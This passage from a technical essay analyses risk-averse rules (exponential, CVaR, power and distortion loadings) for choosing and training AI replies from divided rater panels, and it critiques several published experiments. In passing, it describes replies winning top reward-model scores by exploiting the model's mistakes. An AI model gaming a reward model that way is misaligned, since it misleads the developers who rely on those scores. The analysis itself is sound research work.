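| Power, $r = 0.861$ | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Exponential, $a = 0.141$ | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponential, $a = 1$ | 0.49 | 1.85 | 1.36 |

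At $a = 1$, exaggerating has nearly seven times as much effect as under the mean. It also changes the decision, because A's price of 1 lies between 0.49 and 1.85. When $a$ is above about 0.51, one rater in ten can block a reply that everyone else scored 5 in favour of one like A. Protecting a minority of 10% makes this possible, because the formula treats sincere and insincere scores of 1 the same way.

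The rating scale limits how much an exaggerating rater can raise the price, because nobody can report a complaint above 4. Reward-model scores often have no such limit. If the tenth complaint were 8 instead of 4, the exponential price at $a = 1$ would be 5.70, and each further point of complaint would add nearly a full point to the price. Under the power rule the price would be only 1.10, because the most dissatisfied rater's weight stays at 13.8% however large the complaint. Fixed rank weights can still be large, though, since CVaR over the worst 20% gives that rater half the weight on a panel of ten.

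If the price is set at a quantile of the complaints, a rater who wants it to be as close as possible to their own complaint has no incentive to exaggerate. Someone whose complaint is above the quantile can't raise the price by exaggerating, and reporting a smaller complaint can only move the price further from what they want. However, the price ignores how severe the complaints above the quantile are, including the sincere ones.

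### Charging raters for their influence

Park and colleagues study raters who report how strongly they favour each of two answers, as percentages that add up to 100. In their example, one rater favours the first answer by 60 to 40 and all the others favour the second by 80 to 20. The rule for combining the reports takes the lowest support each answer gets, which is 20 for the first and 40 for the second, and rescales the two to add up to 100. If everyone reports honestly, the result is 33 to 67. If the lone rater reports 87 to 13 instead, the result becomes 60 to 40, which is what that rater wanted. This works however many other raters there are, because the rule uses only the lowest support for each answer.

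To discourage exaggeration, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The combined opinion is the one with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each rater pays for the harm their report does to the others, which is the others' total distance from the combined opinion minus the smallest total distance possible for them without that rater. Park and colleagues prove that if raters care only about the charge and the distance between the combined opinion and their own, honesty is the best strategy whatever anyone else reports. With suitable measures of distance, the mechanism produces their family of aggregation rules.

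We can apply the same idea to ratings by using squared distance, which makes the combined complaint the mean. If $m$ is the mean of all $n$ complaints and $m_{-i}$ is the mean without rater $i$, that rater's charge is

$$(n - 1)(m - m_{-i})^2$$

On B's panel, each unhappy rater pays 1.14 and each happy rater pays 0.07. The unhappy raters pay 16 times as much for an equally honest answer because their answers move the result further. The ratio is the same if the mechanism averages $e^{aL}$ to produce the exponential price. A developer who wants to protect a dissatisfied minority would therefore charge its members the most for taking part.

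The charge also has to be practical. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect it as a tax or that a company could adjust what it pays raters. Their experiments cover personalised and combined reward models but not the charge. Paid crowdworkers may care little about how the finished model behaves, so they have less reason to exaggerate. People who rate replies from a system they use every day have more to gain from exaggerating, and a developer can't easily charge them.

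## Experiments that choose AI outputs by a loaded score

When Zou and colleagues tested the exponential principle with human raters in DARC, the mean rating of the chosen replies rose. A loading should lower that mean slightly, because a rule that penalizes disagreement sometimes passes over the reply with the highest mean rating. What a developer can learn from the experiment depends on why the mean rose instead.

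### How DARC selects a reply

DARC is a form of best-of-N selection. Each candidate reply gets a set of satisfaction scores, and the basic rule picks the reply with the highest exponential score, which is its mean satisfaction minus the loading. Zou and colleagues set the aversion parameter to 1.

They also tried two variants. DARC-τ discards replies whose loading is above a cap, τ, and picks the best of the rest. The cap is set for each prompt so that about a quarter of the replies pass. DARC-ε keeps every reply whose exponential score is within 0.25 of the best, then picks the one with the smallest standard deviation.

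DARC-ε can avoid a disputed reply that the basic rule would accept. With an aversion parameter of only 0.05, reply B scores 4.13 and reply A scores 4, so the basic rule picks B. DARC-ε treats both as near-best and picks A, because all ten raters agree on it.

Both variants lose the exponential score's monotonicity, so they can pick a reply that no rater prefers. Suppose ten raters all give reply A a 4, while nine give reply B a 4 and the tenth gives it a 5. With an aversion parameter of 1, A scores 4 and B scores 4.07, so DARC-ε counts both as near-best and picks A for its smaller deviation. Similarly, a cap of 0.1 would exclude a reply with five 5s and five 4s, whose loading is 0.12, and leave A.

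### What the human raters said

Five annotators scored each reply from 0 to 10. Zou and colleagues say they used some annotators' ratings to select replies and others' to evaluate them. This matters because a reply that ranks first on a few ratings often just happened to get higher scores from those annotators than it would from others. The baseline picks the reply with the highest mean score.

| Rule | Mean score | Rater deviation | Worst 10% of prompts |
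|---|---|---|---|
| **All prompts** | | | |
| Highest mean | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| **High-disagreement prompts** | | | |
| Highest mean | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| DARC-τ | 8.11 | 0.65 | 7.35 |
| DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The high-disagreement prompts are the fifth of prompts on which raters disagreed most. The last column averages the replies' mean ratings over the prompts on which each rule did worst, so it measures how bad the worst replies were. No column shows how the least satisfied raters fared, although protecting them is the main reason for a loading.

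Zou and colleagues also sorted 500 prompts into five equal groups by how much raters disagreed about the baseline's reply. They then compared DARC-ε with the baseline in each group:

| Disagreement about the baseline's reply | Average gain | Prompts better | Prompts tied | Prompts worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.13 | 11 | 80 | 9 |
| Second | 0.24 | 17 | 71 | 12 |
| Third | 0.45 | 34 | 55 | 11 |
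| Fourth | 0.76 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Highest fifth | 1.04 | 51 | 45 | 4 |

Part of this pattern may come from the sorting. Most scores are near the top of the scale, so a large deviation usually means that a rater gave the baseline's reply an unusually low score. If the same ratings also count towards the baseline's mean, almost any other reply will look better. The baseline's mean does not drop on the high-disagreement prompts in the first table, but those must be different prompts, since DARC-ε gains only 0.72 on them.

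One of the paper's examples asks whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, violates Americans' rights. The baseline's reply, which argues that it does, scored 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC-ε chose a reply that explains the agency's legal basis, which scored 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The mean rose from 5.0 to 7.2 (the paper prints 7.6). Choosing by the plain average of these ratings would therefore have given the same reply as DARC-ε, as it would in all three of the paper's examples.

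### Why the mean went up

Zou and colleagues give a statistical reason why a charge for spread could raise the mean. With $K$ candidates and $n$ raters, they show that every candidate's true mean is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no lower than

$$\hat\mu - c\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

minus a smaller term that is the same for every candidate. Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidate's ratings, and $c$ is a constant. A disputed reply is more likely to get a high mean by luck, so choosing the highest lower bound avoids some false winners. The penalty shrinks as the panel grows, as a charge for sampling error should.

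This effect is probably too weak to explain the results. If five annotators rate each reply and some are kept for evaluation, at most four are left for selection. Panels that small often include none of a disputed reply's critics, and then there is no spread to penalise.

A more likely explanation is that the baseline was the reply a reward model scored highest, not the one with the highest human mean, and that people judged it afterwards. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues report how DARC-ε did when it selected replies by a reward model's scores, and the mean, deviation and worst-10% figures are identical to those in the human results. A baseline chosen by a reward model can be easy to beat, because a reply may get the top score by exploiting the model's mistakes.

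The results for a rival method, Best-of-Poisson, support this explanation. It discards some candidates at random and picks the highest-scoring of the rest. It raised the mean human score from 7.56 to 7.79, which would be surprising if the selection scores were accurate, since discarding good candidates at random should usually lower the score. Two other rivals with no charge for disagreement reached 7.82 and 7.83, so the basic rule, at 7.84, is barely ahead of them, and only DARC-ε is clearly ahead.

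If this is right, the experiment shows that people prefer replies whose reward-model scores are high and stable, but not what happens when a developer adds a loading to the ratings of a divided panel. One comparison looks more like the expected trade-off. When the candidates came from a model trained to tolerate mislabelled comparisons, DARC-ε lowered the deviation from 0.69 to 0.58 and the mean only slightly, from 8.17 to 8.15.

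The paper also reports a trade-off score, which is the mean minus about twice the deviation. The score is weak evidence for DARC because the rules already penalise spread when they choose outputs. Two of the printed scores are too high. On high-disagreement prompts, the basic rule's mean and deviation give 6.70, not 7.00, and those of DARC-ε give 7.04, not 7.34. After correction, both are still well above the baseline's 5.62, but the basic rule falls below DARC-τ's 6.81.

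Other figures are harder to reconcile. A second appendix compares DARC-ε with the baseline on absolute human ratings and gives an average gain of 0.13, a quarter of the 0.52 in the main results. For the 20% of prompts where raters disagreed most about the baseline's reply, the gain is 0.35 instead of 1.04. The paper also lists some rater deviations between 0.012 and 0.033, which five whole-number scores can't produce. The smallest nonzero deviation is 0.45, when four raters agree and the fifth differs by one point. The gain is positive throughout, but its size is uncertain.

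### Rewording as a substitute for a panel

When no panel of raters is available, DARC has a language model reword each reply without changing its meaning, then scores all the versions with a reward model. It uses the spread of these scores as a proxy for disagreement among raters. With eight versions per reply, this added about 2% to the total response time.

Zou and colleagues checked the substitute against human disagreement about the baseline's replies. The rank correlation was 0.65, or 0.41 after they controlled for mean reward and reply length. Of the 100 prompts with the largest spread under rewording, 64 were among the 100 that divided raters most.

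Disagreement among raters can differ greatly from the reward model's sensitivity to rewording. Raters all gave the same score to an answer to a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, but the reward model's scores for reworded versions varied greatly, with a deviation of 3.2. Another reply worked through a probability problem but stopped before the final number. Raters disagreed about how much that mattered, with a deviation of 1.64, while the reward model gave every version the same score.

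The check also used only one reply per prompt. Its correlation across prompts shows that rewording can help find prompts that divide people, but not that it can identify which of several replies to the same prompt divides them, which is what DARC requires.

An appendix uses these reward-model scores for the paper's only direct contest between different loadings. The candidates came from a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

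| Rule | Mean reward | Deviation under rewording | Worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 6.31 | 3.14 | 5.11 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 5.73 | 3.01 | 5.16 |
| Mean minus deviation | 5.81 | 2.83 | 5.23 |
| Exponential (DARC) | 5.92 | 2.73 | 5.38 |
| DARC-ε | 6.18 | 2.53 | 5.51 |

Every loading lowers the mean here, as theory predicts. The exponential score does better than CVaR and mean minus deviation in every column, but this is weak evidence about the principles themselves. With so few scores per reply, CVaR over the worst 10% is just the lowest score. Each rule is also reported at only one setting, so we can't tell whether the exponential score does better because of its principle or its setting.

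The exponential score's better result than mean minus deviation is also odd. On each prompt, the mean-minus-deviation rule picks the candidate with the highest mean minus a multiple of the deviation. If the reported figures come from the scores used for selection, no other rule choosing from the same candidates can have both a higher average mean and a lower average deviation. The exponential rule has both, so the selection and reporting scores must have differed.

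### Bad outputs and divided raters

Other experiments apply insurers' formulas to AI outputs, but the spread they charge for comes from the model. Suppose an erratic system gives a bad reply to one prompt in ten, which every rater scores 1, and gets 5s from everyone on the rest. A divisive system gets a 1 from one rater in ten on every prompt and a 5 from the others. Both have a mean complaint of 0.4, but CVaR over the worst 10% depends on what we rank:

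| Worst 10% of | Erratic system | Divisive system |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, ranked by mean complaint | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Raters of each reply, averaged over replies | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| All individual ratings pooled | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A developer who ranks replies will try to fix the erratic system and see little wrong with the divisive one. A developer who ranks raters will do the opposite. One who pools all the ratings will detect both problems but can't tell them apart.

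*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for keeping a distortion measure of human toxicity ratings below a chosen limit when only an automated score is available once the system is in use. The developer first collects human ratings for many candidate replies to a set of test prompts. For each possible cutoff on the automated score, the method keeps the replies below the cutoff and records the worst human rating among them for each prompt. It then sorts these worst ratings across prompts and weights them by rank, using the same formula as a distortion price.

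The developer then adds a margin for sampling error and uses the highest cutoff for which the result stays within the limit at that cutoff and every lower one. In use, the system generates replies until one scores below the cutoff. With enough test prompts, the human measure stays within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, however inaccurate the automated score is. If the score is poor, the system only has to generate more replies before one passes. The guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts.

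Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, with 40 replies to each from Llama 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts to set the cutoff and the rest to check it. CVaR over the worst 50%, 25% and 10% stayed within the limit. Their margin was less cautious than two existing ones, so the system needed fewer attempts per prompt. The number of attempts also fell as the automated score became more accurate.

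However, a toxicity classifier called Detoxify rated these replies in place of a human annotator, and versions of it retrained on biased data supplied the automated score. The experiment therefore tests the method's statistics but provides no evidence about human raters. By default, the method also averages the annotators' scores before measuring the tail, so it would count the divisive system as safe.

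A developer could change that by replacing the average with a loaded price for each reply, such as the exponential price of its panel's complaints. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the developer computes the human score, so it would limit how often the system gives replies with a high price. The developer would need a panel to rate every candidate reply to the test prompts.

### Training on the worst outputs

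Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, build this kind of charge into training. They start from Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost, and limits the average cost. Their method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. If $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_{\text{new}}(q)$ are the costs at quantile $q$, RAD requires

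$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)^+ dq \geq \kappa$$

where $w$ sets how much each quantile counts and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. When $w$ rises with $q$, the weighted average of the costs is a concave distortion price. For example, $w(q) = 2q$ gives the Gini rule at its strongest setting, $\theta = 1$.

The requirement counts only the quantiles at which the new model is better. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 1, and the new one has a cost of 0 nine times in ten and 20 otherwise. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9, even though the average cost has doubled. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds in full only if no quantile gets worse, but say that any worsening usually approaches zero during training.

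They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with seven weightings and compared each version with Safe RLHF. They used the cost model to classify which replies were safe. For a set of adversarial prompts outside the training data, they used GPT-4o-mini to pick which model's reply was less harmful.

| Weighting | Safe replies | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
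| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear (Gini) | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF produced 93% safe replies. The weightings that emphasise high costs mostly did a little better, while equal weights and the single quantile did worse. For several weightings, the differences on the adversarial prompts are small compared with the variation between training runs. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, as expected, since CVaR depends only on the tail.

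This is the broadest of these comparisons of distortion rules. The "exponential" row is also a distortion rule, since it weights costs by an exponential function of their rank, whereas the exponential principle uses an exponential function of their size. But the cost model gives each reply a single number, learned from pooled comparisons, so any disagreement has disappeared before RAD applies its weights. The experiment can therefore show which weighting makes harmful replies rarer, but not which one treats a divided panel best.

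With RAD, the developer has to choose the weighting before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model whose caution the user can adjust afterwards. The model receives a risk level $\alpha$ along with the prompt, and training raises the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the replies it might write. A second network learns the threshold in the formula that turns CVaR into an ordinary average. They found that the adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each level, and that changing selected parameters according to $\alpha$ controlled risk more reliably than stating the level in the prompt.

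A developer could use the same design to adjust a loading for disagreement after training, but the current method doesn't respond to disagreement. If a model always answered a prompt with reply B, the reward would be the same every time. The average of the worst 10% would then equal the overall average, so the loading would be zero even though two raters gave B a 1.

### A test of the principles on the same panel

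No published experiment seems to compare the variance, exponential, Esscher and distortion principles on the same panels of human ratings. Such a test could use several hundred prompts with about ten candidate replies each, and the same hundred people would rate every reply to a given prompt. Each selection rule would choose a reply using ratings from ten of those people, and the other ninety people's ratings would be used to evaluate the choice. The plain mean would have to use the same ten people's ratings as the other rules, so that any difference comes from the loading. Asking people to rate some replies twice would help separate mistakes from lasting disagreement.

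The rules also need settings of comparable strength. One option is to set them all to the point at which they are indifferent between A and B, but they then agree on many other choices. Suppose one reply gets five 5s and five 3s, and another gets nine 4s and one 3. The prices are:

| Rule at the A–B break-even | Five 5s and five 3s | Nine 4s and one 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Exponential | 1.07 | 1.11 |
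| Esscher | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Power | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| CVaR, worst 80% | 1.25 | 1.13 |

Only CVaR picks the second reply. A prompt can't help us choose between the rules if they all pick the same reply, so the researchers would need many prompts, or candidates selected to make the rules disagree. They should also repeat the test with stronger loadings, where the rules differ more.

Deciding which rule did best is harder. With enough raters, each rule will win if we judge by the score it maximises, as the plain mean will if we judge by the mean rating. Researchers therefore need an outcome that none of the rules maximises directly. They could give people assistants that use different rules, then record who stops using them over a few months and why. They could also show people the full spread of ratings for two assistants and ask which they would choose if they didn't know which rater's experience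 would be theirs.
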